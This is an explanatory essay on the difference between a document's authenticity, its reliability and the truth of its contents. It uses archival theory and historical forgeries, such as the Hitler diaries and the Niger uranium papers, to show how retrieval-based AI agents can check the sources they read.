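# Authenticity and Reliability in the Evidence AI Agents Retrieve

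## What authentic, reliable and true mean for a document

Anyone who relies on a document has to settle whether it is authentic and whether its contents are true. A document is authentic if it is what it is presented as, comes from its stated author and date, and has not been altered since. An authentic document can still contain false information. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, gives the example of a certificate that a public authority issues in line with every bureaucratic rule, but whose information is wrong.

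Much of the modern vocabulary for this problem comes from the work of Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia. The problem now also arises for AI agents, language models that search for documents, open them and act over many steps with little human direction. If an agent finds Duranti's certificate on a government website, it can confirm that the web address, the official's name and the seal are in order, but none of those checks will reveal the false entry.

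### Three kinds of authenticity

Diplomatics is the study of how people make documents, what form the documents take and how they reach later readers. It began as a way to tell genuine charters from forgeries, and Duranti wanted to adapt it for archivists who work with modern records. Her 1989 article distinguishes legal, diplomatic and historical authenticity. A document has legal authenticity when a representative of a public authority, such as a notary, guarantees it during or after its creation. It has diplomatic authenticity when its writer followed the practice of the time and place given in the text, and the people competent to create it signed it. Historical authenticity depends only on whether the events in the document took place or the information in it is true.

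Duranti calls these three kinds of authenticity "totally independent of one another" and supports the claim with examples of documents that have some kinds but lack others. If two people draw up a contract in proper form and on real terms but no official attests it, the contract lacks only legal authenticity. A papal brief should contain a formula stating that the pope gave it under the fisherman's ring, his seal. Without the formula, the brief is diplomatically inauthentic, but it may still be legally authentic and its contents may be true. The certificate with the false information is legally and diplomatically authentic but historically inauthentic.

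Lawyers and diplomatists examine a document's form and who made it, while historians, on Duranti's account, judge only its content. Finding that a seal is genuine or forged therefore doesn't prove whether the event the document describes happened. Authenticity and truth can still go together in practice. The early diplomatists tacitly assumed that a document of sound origin was also true. Duranti grants that they had some reason to, because they worked on solemn diplomas from royal and papal chanceries, which were unlikely to put false information into that form. The assumption stopped being safe once scholars applied the method to archival documents of every sort. Authenticity can thus be good evidence of truth for one class of documents and poor evidence for another, and a reader can't tell from authenticity alone which class a document belongs to.

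The opposite case is a type of medieval forgery. Fires, invasions and wars destroyed many charters, and a right with no document to prove it counted as non-existent. Owners who had lost their charters therefore wrote new ones containing the same information. Such a replacement is legally false because its signature and seal are counterfeit. It is also diplomatically false because its form imperfectly reproduces the practice of the time or place it claims to come from. But it is historically authentic, because the owner really held the rights it describes. A reader would be right to reject the charter as a forgery but wrong to conclude that the owner had no rights. An honest owner replacing a lost title and a neighbour inventing one would produce much the same document, so a reader needs other evidence to tell them apart.

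For Duranti, a document can be false without anyone lying. An untrue element can get into it on purpose, through negligence, or by accident even when its maker took reasonable care. She gives the example of a modern birth certificate that bears the wrong date of birth by mistake. It is legally and diplomatically genuine but historically false. The authorities may annul it once they find the error, but it was still genuine when the registry made it. Looking for signs of fraud will not catch this kind of error, because no one committed fraud.

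### Reliability comes from how a record is made

In *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), Duranti returned to the subject with electronic records in mind, this time building her account on two qualities. She starts from the record, a document that somebody makes or receives in the course of an activity. A record is reliable when a reader can treat it as the fact it is evidence of. In her example, an official who holds a reliable certificate of citizenship can treat the bearer as a citizen without re-examining the bearer's birth or naturalisation.

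On this account, a record's reliability depends only on the completeness of its form and on control over the procedure of its creation. A record's form is complete when it has every element that the surrounding legal and social system requires for the record to have its effect, most commonly a date and a signature. The date ties the person making the record to the information in it, and the signature makes that person responsible for the content. Control over the procedure means rules about who may sign which records, whether several people must record the same fact, what route a record takes while it is being completed, and where it is filed. Stricter and more settled rules produce more reliable records.

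Duranti compares two versions of a manager's memo to an employee. In one, the manager signs the memo personally and the records office routes it. In the other, the manager e-mails it directly to the employee, without copying the records office or requesting acknowledgement. Both are originals from the manager, but Duranti holds that a reader can safely act on the information in the signed memo and should verify the information in the e-mail. She also points out that a copy can be more reliable than its original. In Roman towns, municipal officials transcribed private agreements into public registers, and the public procedure gave the transcripts a standing that the private papers might lack.

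In the 1995 article, a record's authenticity depends on what happens to it after its maker has finished with it. A record is authentic when it is the document it claims to be. Secure transmission and controlled keeping protect authenticity by giving grounds for believing that nobody has manipulated or replaced the record. Authentication, the act of declaring a record authentic, adds nothing to its reliability. A record that was a poor guide to the facts when it was written is just as poor a guide after an expert has vouched for it. Duranti applies this to electronic messages, arguing that a message written without a prescribed form or controls on its creation does not become reliable when the sender adds an electronic seal or a time stamp. The seal shows that the message is intact, but its content can still be careless or mistaken.

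Duranti thought the organisations of her day had their priorities wrong, because they spent effort on seals and time stamps while the ease of writing on a computer had produced, in her words, "the sloppiest records creation ever". She concluded that authentic but unreliable records are of no use to anyone. That seems too strong, since an authentic letter full of lies is excellent evidence that its author told those lies, and historians often use such letters. But her conclusion holds for the user she has in mind, who was not present at an event and wants to learn from the record what happened.

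The certificate in Duranti's 1989 article is reliable by her two tests of 1995, because its form is complete and the authority that issued it followed the rules. It is also authentic, yet it is false. Reliability in her sense is therefore a reason to expect truth, and sometimes a strong one, which is why she allows readers to presume that a reliable and authentic record is truthful. But it does not guarantee truth, so a full description of a document needs a separate word for whether its content is true.

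### Accuracy, and words that change their meaning

Archivists later added accuracy as a third component of trustworthiness. Duranti directs InterPARES, an international research project on preserving authentic electronic records. InterPARES Trust's entry for *trustworthiness* defines a record's trustworthiness as its accuracy, reliability and authenticity together. Duranti's *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009) defines accuracy as the truthfulness, exactness, precision or completeness of the data inside a record, where data are the smallest meaningful pieces of information. The paper explains that older diplomatics had no separate concept of accuracy because reliability and authenticity were supposed to cover it. Accuracy became a separate concept because digital data can easily become corrupt when a record passes between people or systems, or when an archive moves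 it to new software.

Accuracy, the new component, overlaps with the old ones. A figure that changes during a software upgrade is inaccurate, and the alteration also counts against authenticity. The InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008) defines accuracy more broadly. It applies the term to whole documents and records as well as to data, and it includes truthfulness, correctness, precision, relevance and the absence of errors or distortions. That definition covers the registry clerk's mistake as well as the software fault. Accuracy in this broad sense is the closest of the three components to truth. Not every archivist includes accuracy. The trustworthiness entry also quotes the archival theorist Heather MacNeil, who in 2000 gave a trustworthy record only two dimensions, reliability and authenticity.

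Different people are also responsible for the three components. A 2008 framework by Duranti, Suderman and Todd, excerpted by InterPARES Trust, holds whoever makes the record solely responsible for its reliability. Responsibility for authenticity and accuracy passes with the record to whoever keeps it next. An archive can therefore preserve an unreliable record perfectly but cannot make it more reliable. The same is true of a website that republishes the record or a search engine that indexes it.

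The same words have different senses in these texts, and "genuine" is the most confusing. In the 1989 article, a document is genuine, in law and diplomatics, when it is what it purports to be, and "authentic" means that it has the formal elements meant to guarantee it. A court sentence with a counterfeit signature in the right place could therefore be authentic without being genuine. By 1995, "authentic" means that a document is what it purports to be, and "genuine" means something close to "truthful". The birth certificate with the wrong date is genuine in the earlier vocabulary but not in the later one.

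"Authentic" also has an archival sense, which *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?* (Duranti, 2022) describes alongside the diplomatic one. Archival science treats a record in relation to the body that created the archive. If an office received a forged letter, trusted it and used it in ordinary business, the letter is authentic with respect to that office because it accurately shows what the office had in front of it when it acted. A diplomatist would still call the letter a forgery. This is a risk for an agent, because "an authentic record from the ministry's files" can be a correct description of a forged letter.

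The meaning of "reliability" also varies. In digital forensics, according to a 2012 article by Duranti and Rogers that InterPARES Trust quotes, it concerns the source of a record, either a reliable person or reliable software. Engineers who build retrieval systems often call a source reliable if its past statements were mostly right. Duranti's reliability belongs to a single record and depends on how somebody made it. A source's history is therefore not enough to establish reliability in Duranti's sense, because a newspaper with an excellent history can print a careless article and an office that nobody has rated can produce a meticulous record.

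Records professionals also mix these meanings. In *Understanding "Authenticity" in Records and Information Management*, Park (2001) surveyed 104 practitioners through eight professional mailing lists in 1998 and sorted their definitions of authenticity into themes. Of 87 definitions, 33 concerned the authority of the source and 27 concerned assuring accuracy. Accuracy was the leading theme among librarians, with 13 of 28 definitions, compared with 7 of 38 among records managers and archivists. The respondents were volunteers, so these shares may not represent either profession as a whole. Park also notes that the librarians were often thinking of the accuracy of catalogue entries, which is different from whether a book's contents are true. Even so, a specialist who calls a document authentic may also mean that it is accurate. The Society of American Archivists warns in its 2005 glossary,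 reproduced in InterPARES Trust's entry for *authenticity*, that authenticity alone does not imply that a record's content is reliable.

From here on the words have fixed senses:

- A **record** is a document that somebody made or received in the course of some activity and kept as evidence of it.
- A document is **authentic** if it is what it claims to be, from the author and date it states, and unaltered since. "Genuine", where it appears, means the same.
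- A document is **reliable** if it can stand for the facts it states, judging by who made it, how, when and under what controls.
- What a document says is **true**, or accurate, if it matches what happened or what is the case.
- An **authentic-but-false source** is a document that is what it claims to be but whose content is wrong, through lying, error or the passage of time.

A source's history of being right is its track record, and the word "reliability" does not cover it.

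### Authentic or forged, true or false

With those senses in place, authenticity and truth give four combinations.

| | What it says is true | What it says is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | A citizenship certificate that the competent office issued to someone who is a citizen | A birth certificate from the registry with the wrong date of birth |
| **Forged** | A medieval owner's replacement for a lost charter, restating rights he really held | The Donation of Constantine, a supposed fourth-century grant to Pope Sylvester |

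The Donation is the familiar kind of bad document, a forgery recording an event that never happened. The humanist Lorenzo Valla exposed it in the fifteenth century. A method that detects only forgeries will catch the Donation, but it will also reject the replacement charter, whose content is true, and let the birth certificate through.

Forgery applies to a whole document, but truth and falsity apply to single statements, so the table's columns are cruder than its rows. The birth certificate has the wrong date but very likely the right name and parents. Duranti describes a person who copies an invitation to get into an event he was not invited to. The copy is a forgery. Its details are accurate, since the event took place at the stated time and place and the hosts did send out invitations in that form, but it is false as evidence that he was a guest. Whether such a document counts as true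 depends on what someone wants to prove with it, so an agent has to know which claim it is testing before it can place a document in the table.

A document can also change columns without being altered. If the citizen in the table later gives up her citizenship, her certificate will be as authentic as before, but anyone who takes it as proof of her present status will be wrong.

The table sorts documents by facts that an observer with full knowledge would have, so reliability has no row or column of its own. A reader who has just found a certificate does not know which column it belongs in, and estimates this from who made it and under what controls. That estimate requires knowing where the document came from, and AI systems can lose this information before they start writing an answer.

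### How documents reach an AI system

Many AI systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds relevant text and a language model uses it to write an answer. The system first splits each document into short passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then shortlists the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's, and a second model, the reranker, puts the shortlist in order. Splitting can separate a passage from the text that identifies its origin. Hou and Chen (2026), in *ConTra*, give the example of a financial table that depends on a heading for the company's name and the year. If the heading is in another passage, the search may return a similar table for the wrong company, and a reranker that processes only the table cannot detect the error. They measured the effect of this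 loss on a test collection that emphasises such passages, by having a small language model write a brief context for each one. The share of relevant passages that reached a shortlist of 15 rose from 77 to 85 per cent. The quality of the final ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.65 to 0.76 when both the search and the reranker used the added context. A different system, which included the context only in the vectors, scored 0.82 before reranking but 0.73 afterwards, because the reranker received the passages without their context. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also attributes the poor results of splitting text into single propositions to the loss of document context. These experiments measure whether a system finds the right passage, but not whether the model that writes the answer can identify who wrote the passage, when, and in what kind of document.

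Search agents repeat the process many times. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) describes them as running loops of searching, reading and inference, often with a planner that divides the work among several sub-agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a minimal design in which an agent can search the web, fetch a page, or stop and answer. A search returns only a title, an address and a snippet for each result, so the agent sees a whole page only if it chooses to fetch it. One error the paper lists is relying on snippets without opening the source. An agent that does this may never see the signature, the date or the heading that identifies the document. Long searches add a summarizing step, since an agent cannot keep every page in view. The research agents in *QUEST* (2026), for example, maintain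 compact summaries of what they have gathered. A summary can keep the source with the finding, but a careless one can turn "the registry's certificate gives his date of birth as 3 May" into "he was born on 3 May". A sub-agent or the model writing the final answer then receives the statement without a document to check it against.

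## Checking that a document is what it claims to be

An agent that has opened the whole document still has to find out whether it is authentic. In ancient law, according to Duranti's 1989 article, a document's authenticity came from the place that kept it, such as a temple, public office, treasury or archive, and was not a property of the document itself.

The rule spared judges from having to examine each document, but it depended on the keepers' control over what came in. People eventually began bringing forgeries to the designated offices to give them authenticity. According to Duranti, nobody tried to work out criteria for recognising a forgery until the sixth century. Justinian's civil code then introduced some practical rules, and papal decretals later added more. These rules covered only the outward form of documents that the imperial and papal chanceries were then issuing, so they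 didn't help with documents from earlier centuries, which authorities often used to support political or religious claims.

An agent may accept a web page as authentic because of the site that hosts it. This is a sensible starting point, because a national statistics office has good reason to keep strangers' tables off its website. But many respected sites also carry documents that other people wrote. A court may post the exhibits that both sides filed, a regulator may post letters from the public, and a university may give every student space for files. The address then shows that the institution received or hosted the document, but it may never have checked who wrote it. Outsiders can also break into a site, or buy an address that its owner has let lapse. An agent has to know whose documents a site carries before it can conclude much from the name of the host.

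### What Mabillon examined

In 1643 the Bollandists, a society of scholars in Antwerp, began publishing the *Acta Sanctorum*, which sifted the testimonies about each saint's life to separate fact from legend. Daniel van Papenbroeck's introduction to the 1675 volume set out general principles for telling whether old parchments were authentic. He applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings and declared a charter of the Merovingian king Dagobert I to be a forgery. Duranti holds that he was wrong about this charter. His verdict also discredited all the other Merovingian charters, most of which were in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis.

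Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had lived at Saint-Denis, answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, the treatise that gave diplomatics its name. He divided about two hundred documents into broad categories and analysed every aspect of them that he could. The table lists the main features he examined and what a reader can learn from each.

| Feature | What a mismatch can show | What a match leaves open |
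|---|---|---|
| Material and ink | The sheet is younger than the date on it | A forger may have found old parchment or paper |
| Script, punctuation, abbreviations | The writer worked in another period or region | A skilled imitator may have written it |
| Language | The text has words or usages that did not exist at its date | The forger may know the language of the period |
| Formulas | The drafter did not follow the practice of the office named | The forger may have had a genuine document to copy |
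| Signatures and seals | The person named did not sign or seal it | Someone may have moved a real seal from another document |
| Chancery notes and special signs | The document did not go through the office's routine | The forger may know the routine |

A mismatch is usually stronger evidence than a match, because forgers work hard to produce matches. But a mismatch doesn't prove forgery. A monk who copied a worn charter two centuries later would have used the parchment and script of his own day, and clerks sometimes left out a formula. Mabillon's large collection gave him some protection against condemning documents like these, because someone who has examined two hundred charters has an idea of how much genuine ones vary. An agent that has retrieved only three letters from a ministry does not, and it may take the fourth for a forgery because the heading looks different. An agent that finds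 a forged file on a website and then discards everything else there would be repeating Papenbroeck's mistake of extending one bad verdict too far.

Much of what an agent reads reaches it as extracted text, so it can't examine the parchment, ink or seal. A scan shows what a signature looks like but doesn't let the agent test the paper. The agent can still check the language, set phrases, names, titles and dates. These checks can be powerful, as three famous forgeries show.

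### How three forgeries came to light

In the fourteenth century the humanist Petrarch showed that privileges supposedly granted to Austria by Caesar Augustus and Nero were forgeries. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla tested the Donation of Constantine, which purported to record the emperor's gift of Rome and the western empire to Pope Sylvester. He had no original parchment to examine, so he worked on the wording. The text counts "satraps" among the great men of Rome, though the Romans had no officials of that name. It also mentions Constantinople as the seat of a patriarch at a date when the city did not yet have that name or that rank. Such a large transfer of power should have left other evidence, but Valla found no historian who described it and no sign that the popes had ever taken possession. A copyist could have slipped one odd word into a genuine text, but several anachronisms together with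 the lack of any other record are much harder to explain.

The forged Hitler diaries passed a handwriting test. In April 1982, two journalists from the German magazine *Stern* showed the country's Federal Archives some loose sheets that seemed to be in Hitler's hand. *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* is an account by Henke, the archivist who dealt with them. The journalists gave him no details of where the sheets came from and did not mention diaries. Henke could not test the sheets historically without any sign of which office or party agency had produced them, so he advised *Stern* to consult handwriting and scientific experts. A state police laboratory compared four of the sheets with real Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives and concluded that the writing seemed to be his. An American and a Swiss expert agreed.

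A private collector, the businessman Fritz Stiefel, had made a worse comparison. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had spent years selling him supposed Nazi relics, including forged Hitler manuscripts. When Stiefel first saw a diary, he compared it with those manuscripts and it passed, according to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries*. The match showed only that the diary and the manuscripts had the same writer, Kujau. Forged samples don't explain the whole failure, because the police had genuine ones and still got it wrong. Handwriting analysis eventually found clear differences between the diaries and authenticated samples, according to EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax*.

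Tests of the paper took longer. In July 1982 the Federal Archives sent nine documents to the federal criminal police, whose expert reported in March 1983 that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. He wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding. *Stern*, which according to *Dawn* paid 9.3 million marks for the diaries, announced on 22 April 1983 that it had sixty volumes, without waiting for his conclusion.

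Henke obtained three of them. He and a colleague, Klaus Oldenhage, examined them separately so that neither could influence the other. They found that a newspaper reader of the time would have known almost everything in them. They also found mistakes. One entry mentioned a law that the government never issued. In another, dated 9 January 1934, Hitler tried to stop President Hindenburg from sparing the Dutchman whom the Nazis blamed for the Reichstag fire. Reich Chancellery records showed that Hindenburg had refused mercy three days earlier. An entry for June 1934 gave the justice minister a title that was not officially used until October.

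Some officials at the interior ministry still had doubts, so *Stern* sent four more volumes. Within hours the archivists had identified the forger's sources. He had copied from the Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, repeating many of their errors and adding his own. Domarus printed a telegram in which Hitler congratulated a general, Ritter von Epp, on the fiftieth anniversary of joining the army. In the diary, von Epp instead congratulates Hitler, who was only 48. Two federal agencies then found that the paper, binding and ink did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s, and the Federal Archives announced the forgery on 6 May.

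Kujau's copying shows that a forged document can agree with published sources because the forger copied from them. The diaries and Domarus's book gave many of the same events on the same dates, but this didn't confirm that the diaries were authentic, because Kujau had taken those events from the book. The diaries are also a good test of the rule of deposit. Dawn reported that *Stern*'s parent company planned to give them to Germany's national archive. If the archive puts scans online, an agent will find a forged text on a reputable archive's website.

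In the Niger case, reports of a uranium deal with Iraq reached Washington about a year before the documents did. Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* lists two CIA reports, from October 2001 and February 2002, that relied on information from a foreign government's service. The later report included what was supposed to be the "verbatim text" of an agreement. A transcript has no letterhead or signature, so analysts had only the wording to test. *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, says US agencies obtained the documents in October 2002. That same month, State Department analysts thought the documents were probably not authentic. Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* reports that the committee faulted the CIA for not obtaining and examining them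 until well after they became available. In the meantime, the CIA kept reporting that Iraq was trying to buy African uranium.

In February 2003 the United States gave the documents to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was inspecting Iraq for the UN. The inspectors asked the governments of Iraq and Niger about the reported deal, and both denied it had taken place. The inspectors also compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of real correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government, which was stronger evidence than a denial from the accused. On 7 March the agency's director general told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", a finding set out in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* and shared by outside experts. Four days later, the CIA memo *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium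 From Niger* (2003) conceded the point.

Some of the errors were crude. CNN (2003) cited sources who described the president's supposed signature as "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, was on paper from Niger's military government of the 1980s, and its signatory had not been foreign minister for 14 years. The Independent reported mixed-up letterheads, confused dates and a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier. Its reporter gave copies downloaded at an internet café to an interviewee, who scoffed at the mistakes as he read. A reader with a list of Niger's ministers could have caught several of these errors in a plain text copy.

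The inspectors did better than Stiefel because their samples came from the issuing government, not from the person supplying the suspect documents. Their finding discredited only the allegations that rested on these papers, and the agency promised to follow up any further evidence that Iraq had tried to import uranium. The same comparison could not have caught the Curveball reports, another part of the case against Iraq, because they were authentic records of an informant's false story.

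### Identity and integrity

From 1999 to 2002, archivists in the InterPARES research project worked out what evidence an electronic record needs to be accepted as authentic. In *Providing Grounds for Trust II*, MacNeil reports that they divided authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from every other record, including the names of its author and addressee, its dates, its subject, its attachments, and its link to other records of the same activity, such as a file number. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects.

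A record has integrity in this sense if the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered, even if some bits of the file have changed. An authentic copy of an e-mail may contain only the text, as long as the author, recipients and date are clear, but a copy of a map has to keep its colours. A record can lose its identity even when its words stay the same, as happens when a retrieval system separates a passage from its heading.

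MacNeil also distinguishes presuming authenticity from verifying it. Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that a record is authentic if an office relied on it in ordinary business, and for paper they accepted continuous custody as sufficient grounds. Presuming that an electronic record is authentic requires more evidence, because software rebuilds the record from stored data each time someone opens it and can change it in the process. InterPARES therefore asks for evidence of controls, such as limits on who can alter records, protection against loss, and rules for deciding which copy is authoritative. The more of these controls an organisation has, and the better it applies them, the stronger the presumption.

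If the presumption of authenticity is weak, someone has to verify the record by examining it and other evidence about it. MacNeil's methods include comparing it with copies kept elsewhere, looking it up in a register of incoming and outgoing mail, analysing its text or medium, studying audit trails and asking a trusted third party. The standard is circumstantial probability, not certainty. An agent on the open web can rarely inspect an organisation's internal controls, so it usually has to rely on external checks.

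### What an agent can check online

The easiest of these checks is whether the file came from the original publisher's web address. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* explains that a lock symbol in a browser shows that the connection is secure and leads to the site named in the address. This establishes which site delivered the file, but not who wrote it or whether the publisher endorses it. The check fails if an intruder has altered the site, or if the agent mistakes a lookalike address for the real one. It is also nearly useless if the agent reached the site through a link in the suspect document, since a forger can supply the link as well. It is better to find the publisher independently and see whether its index or register lists the document.

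Web archives keep dated copies of pages. A copy from 2021 is good evidence that the address displayed that text in 2021, and comparing it with today's page can reveal an alteration or a false date. The copy doesn't show who wrote the text or whether it is genuine, since the archive may have copied a forgery. Archives also miss many pages, so the lack of a copy means little, and they sometimes assemble a page from parts collected on different days. Duranti's 2009 article contrasts a snapshot of a web page, whose content is fixed, with pages that change according to the user's input or outside data. An agent that relies on a changing page should save its own snapshot, because others may be unable to retrieve the same content.

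A file hash is a short string of characters calculated from all the bits in a file. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. If an agent's copy has the hash that the publisher lists, the agent has the file that the publisher described. A match doesn't show who wrote the file, since a forged file has a hash like any other. A match also doesn't help if the file and the listed hash came from the same untrusted page, because anyone who replaced the file could also have replaced the hash. The hash also changes if an archive converts a report to another format, even though the record keeps its integrity in MacNeil's sense. After a mismatch, an agent should therefore compare the two texts before it suspects tampering.

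A digital signature links a file to the holder of a secret key, which the signer's software uses to create the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certification authority issues a certificate stating whose key that is. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing, and the certificate is evidence of who signed it. Duranti compares the signature to a seal and points out that authentication of any kind guarantees a record only at the moment when somebody attaches it. It does not establish what happened before then. In the last article of her diplomatics series, she similarly wrote that technology can ensure that a fax matches the page sent but not that the page was genuine. Likewise, an office that scans a forged letter and signs the scan produces a forgery with a valid signature. The check can also go wrong if someone steals the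 secret key or the authority certifies the wrong person. MacNeil warns that digital signatures are not enough to maintain authenticity over long periods and changes of technology.

Custody records show who has held a document, when, and what they did to it. Duranti notes that archivists treat an unbroken chain of responsible and legitimate custody as assurance of integrity until someone proves otherwise. For electronic records, InterPARES extends the chain to cover storage, retrieval and display. It requires an archive to document when it copied a record, who was responsible, and how the copy relates to what the archive received. But the chain is evidence only for the period after its first entry. An office that accepted a forgery in 1950 may have kept flawless custody records ever since, and the rule of deposit failed for this reason. People can also invent a custody history. A document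 with no history at all, like the sheets that *Stern* brought to Henke, isn't necessarily forged, but a reader should demand much stronger evidence from the other tests.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials combine a hash, a signature and a history of the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops them as an open standard for recording where digital content came from. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of the technical specification, dated 5 January, and version 2.4 has since followed. C2PA announced that version 2.3 made credentials available for plain text documents, so they are relevant to agents that read reports and letters as well as to people who look at photographs.

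A camera or editing program that supports the standard creates a manifest, a list of statements about the file, which can include when and where someone made it, what edits they made with which tools, and whether they used AI. The program adds a hash of the content and signs the manifest with its key, then usually embeds the manifest in the file. Software that later opens the file recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If every check passes, the content and the manifest have not changed since signing, and the signer is on the list.

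In its explainer for version 2.4, C2PA says that knowing a file's provenance is not enough to establish whether its content is "true, accurate or factual". C2PA also does not judge whether the provenance statements themselves are true. A valid credential means that those statements are well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a trust list. An older version of the specification already ruled out judging provenance data "good" or "bad". In the explainer, C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, which is closer to MacNeil's concept of integrity than to her full concept of authenticity. The core standard does not deal directly with the identity of people or organisations, though extensions can add it, so a valid credential might identify a camera without revealing who was holding it.

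The history in a credential can have gaps. If someone crops a picture with a program that does not support the standard, the manifest may not record the crop. Anyone who later opens the picture in a program that does support it and signs again implicitly vouches for the crop. A combined work such as a montage can include the credentials of the pictures that went into it, but usually not the original files. A later reader can't recheck those files and has to rely on a record that the software checked them when it made the montage.

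People can also remove credentials. The standard supports invisible watermarks and fingerprints that can help software find a missing manifest stored elsewhere, but using credentials is optional. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without them, and warns against judging a file on that basis alone. An agent that treated every unsigned document as suspect would repeat Papenbroeck's mistake on a far larger scale.

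The most serious failures involve valid credentials on false content. In September 2025, a flaw in a Nikon camera let people obtain genuine Nikon signatures for images that should not have had them. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Adam Horshack, who had found the flaw, then got a valid credential for a picture of a pug flying a plane, which was entirely AI-generated according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Other checking sites continued to accept the false images even after the certificates were revoked, heise online reported. An agent that validates a credential must therefore also check for revocation, and even then the file may come from a device with an undiscovered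 flaw.

### An order of work

The checks work best in an order that begins with what the document claims about itself and leaves the verdict until last:

1. Note the author, date, addressee, subject and version that the document gives. These are the claims to test.
2. Get the whole document, including headings, signatures and attachments. A snippet or a "verbatim text" is not enough.
3. Find the issuer's own copy by a route that does not start from the document, and see whether the issuer lists it.
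4. Validate any signature, credential or published hash, and check for revocation. If a hash differs, compare the texts.
5. If the copy comes from somewhere else, trace its path back to the issuer and note the gaps.
6. Compare names, titles, dates and formulas with documents obtained separately from the same issuer. Search for published text that a forger could have copied.
7. Record a result for this document alone, with the reasons: verified, presumed authentic, unverified or forged.

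The last verdict on that list needs strong grounds. A missing formula or an unfamiliar letterhead has many innocent explanations, but a letter signed by a foreign minister 14 years after he left office has very few. A match in style is weaker evidence than it was in Mabillon's day, since a language model can imitate an agency's letters in seconds. It is harder for a forger to get names and dates right and to match outside records, because that requires knowing what happened.

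Sometimes an agent cannot check a document, for example because the issuer no longer exists or because the document is a leak that the issuer refuses to discuss. The agent should then record the document as unverified, without treating it as forged. An unverified document can still be a useful lead. If a letter is genuine, there may be a reply, an entry in a register or a payment that the agent can look for, though finding one helps only if it doesn't come from whoever supplied the letter. The agent can also work out what would follow if the document were authentic, as long as it states that condition with the conclusion. It should not take a serious or irreversible step based on an unverified document. Genuine letters from the government concerned settled the Niger case, and an agent that cannot get such samples itself can ask the person it works for to request them.

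## Judging whether an authentic document can be relied on

After establishing that a letter really came from a ministry, an agent still has to decide whether to believe what the ministry wrote. In her 1995 article, Duranti lists what a reader who did not witness the facts needs to know about a record. Its maker should have been competent to make that particular record and had a duty to be accurate or a direct interest in accuracy. They should have made it within a reasonable time after the facts, under controlled circumstances and as part of their regular work. An agent can therefore ask about competence, motive, timing and procedure.

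### Competence, motive, timing and procedure

Duranti (2001), in *Concepts, Principles, and Methods for the Management of Electronic Records*, requires a record's author to be competent, with both the authority and the capacity to issue it. A town registrar has the authority to register a birth but did not witness it, so the time of birth in the register comes from a parent or a midwife. An agent should therefore look for the person who observed the fact as well as the official who signed. Competence can also vary between statements in the same document. A police report is good evidence of when the officers arrived at a fight but much weaker evidence of who started it.

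Duranti accepts either a duty or a direct interest as a motive, but the interest has to be in accuracy. A company cares about its safety record and may therefore want the record to look better than it is. A duty can also make records less reliable. MacNeil (1998), in *Trusting Records*, discusses the sociologist Stanley Raffel's observation that hospital staff write defensively about sensitive subjects because they know supervisors will read the records. It is always "patients who die, never doctors who kill them", and the staff always report that they followed the proper procedures.

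Writing an observation down promptly protects against failures of memory, but not against the other reasons testimony can be unreliable. The committee that drafted the US rules of evidence listed perception, memory and narration as the factors in evaluating testimony, in a note included in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A technician can promptly record a wrong figure because they misread the dial or because they decided to lie.

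Procedure makes it harder for any one person to get a mistake or a lie through. MacNeil describes medieval chanceries that gave drafting, copying, registering and sealing to separate branches so that each could prevent fraud at its own stage. The men who kept the seals had to be illiterate, which was supposed to stop them from forging anything. In the 1990s, a Canadian inquiry asked for the defence headquarters' logs of messages from troops in Somalia and found that some entries were empty and others had missing or duplicate serial numbers. Investigators found no evidence of tampering but couldn't rule it out, because the operators had no standard procedures and the security system did not work. The inquiry concluded that the logs were not a reliable record, without needing to show that anyone had lied.

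### Why authentication does not settle the matter in a US court

American courts also treat a document's authenticity separately from the truth of its contents. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended to December 2024, a party who offers a document must authenticate it, but Rule 901 requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the document is what the party claims it is. Testimony from someone who knows the document can be enough, and so can proof that it came from the public office that keeps such documents.

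Even if the document passes that test, the party may be unable to use it as proof of what it says. The contents are usually hearsay, which the rules define as a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, because the opposing party cannot cross-examine a document. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for the records of a business or other organisation, and its conditions closely match Duranti's.

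| Question | Counterpart in Rule 803(6) | What an agent can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: did the facts come from someone able to know them? | The information came from someone with knowledge | The named observer, the author's post, phrases such as "we understand that" |
| Motive: did the author have a duty or interest to be accurate? | Nothing about the source or circumstances indicates untrustworthiness | Who gains, or escapes blame, if readers believe the statement |
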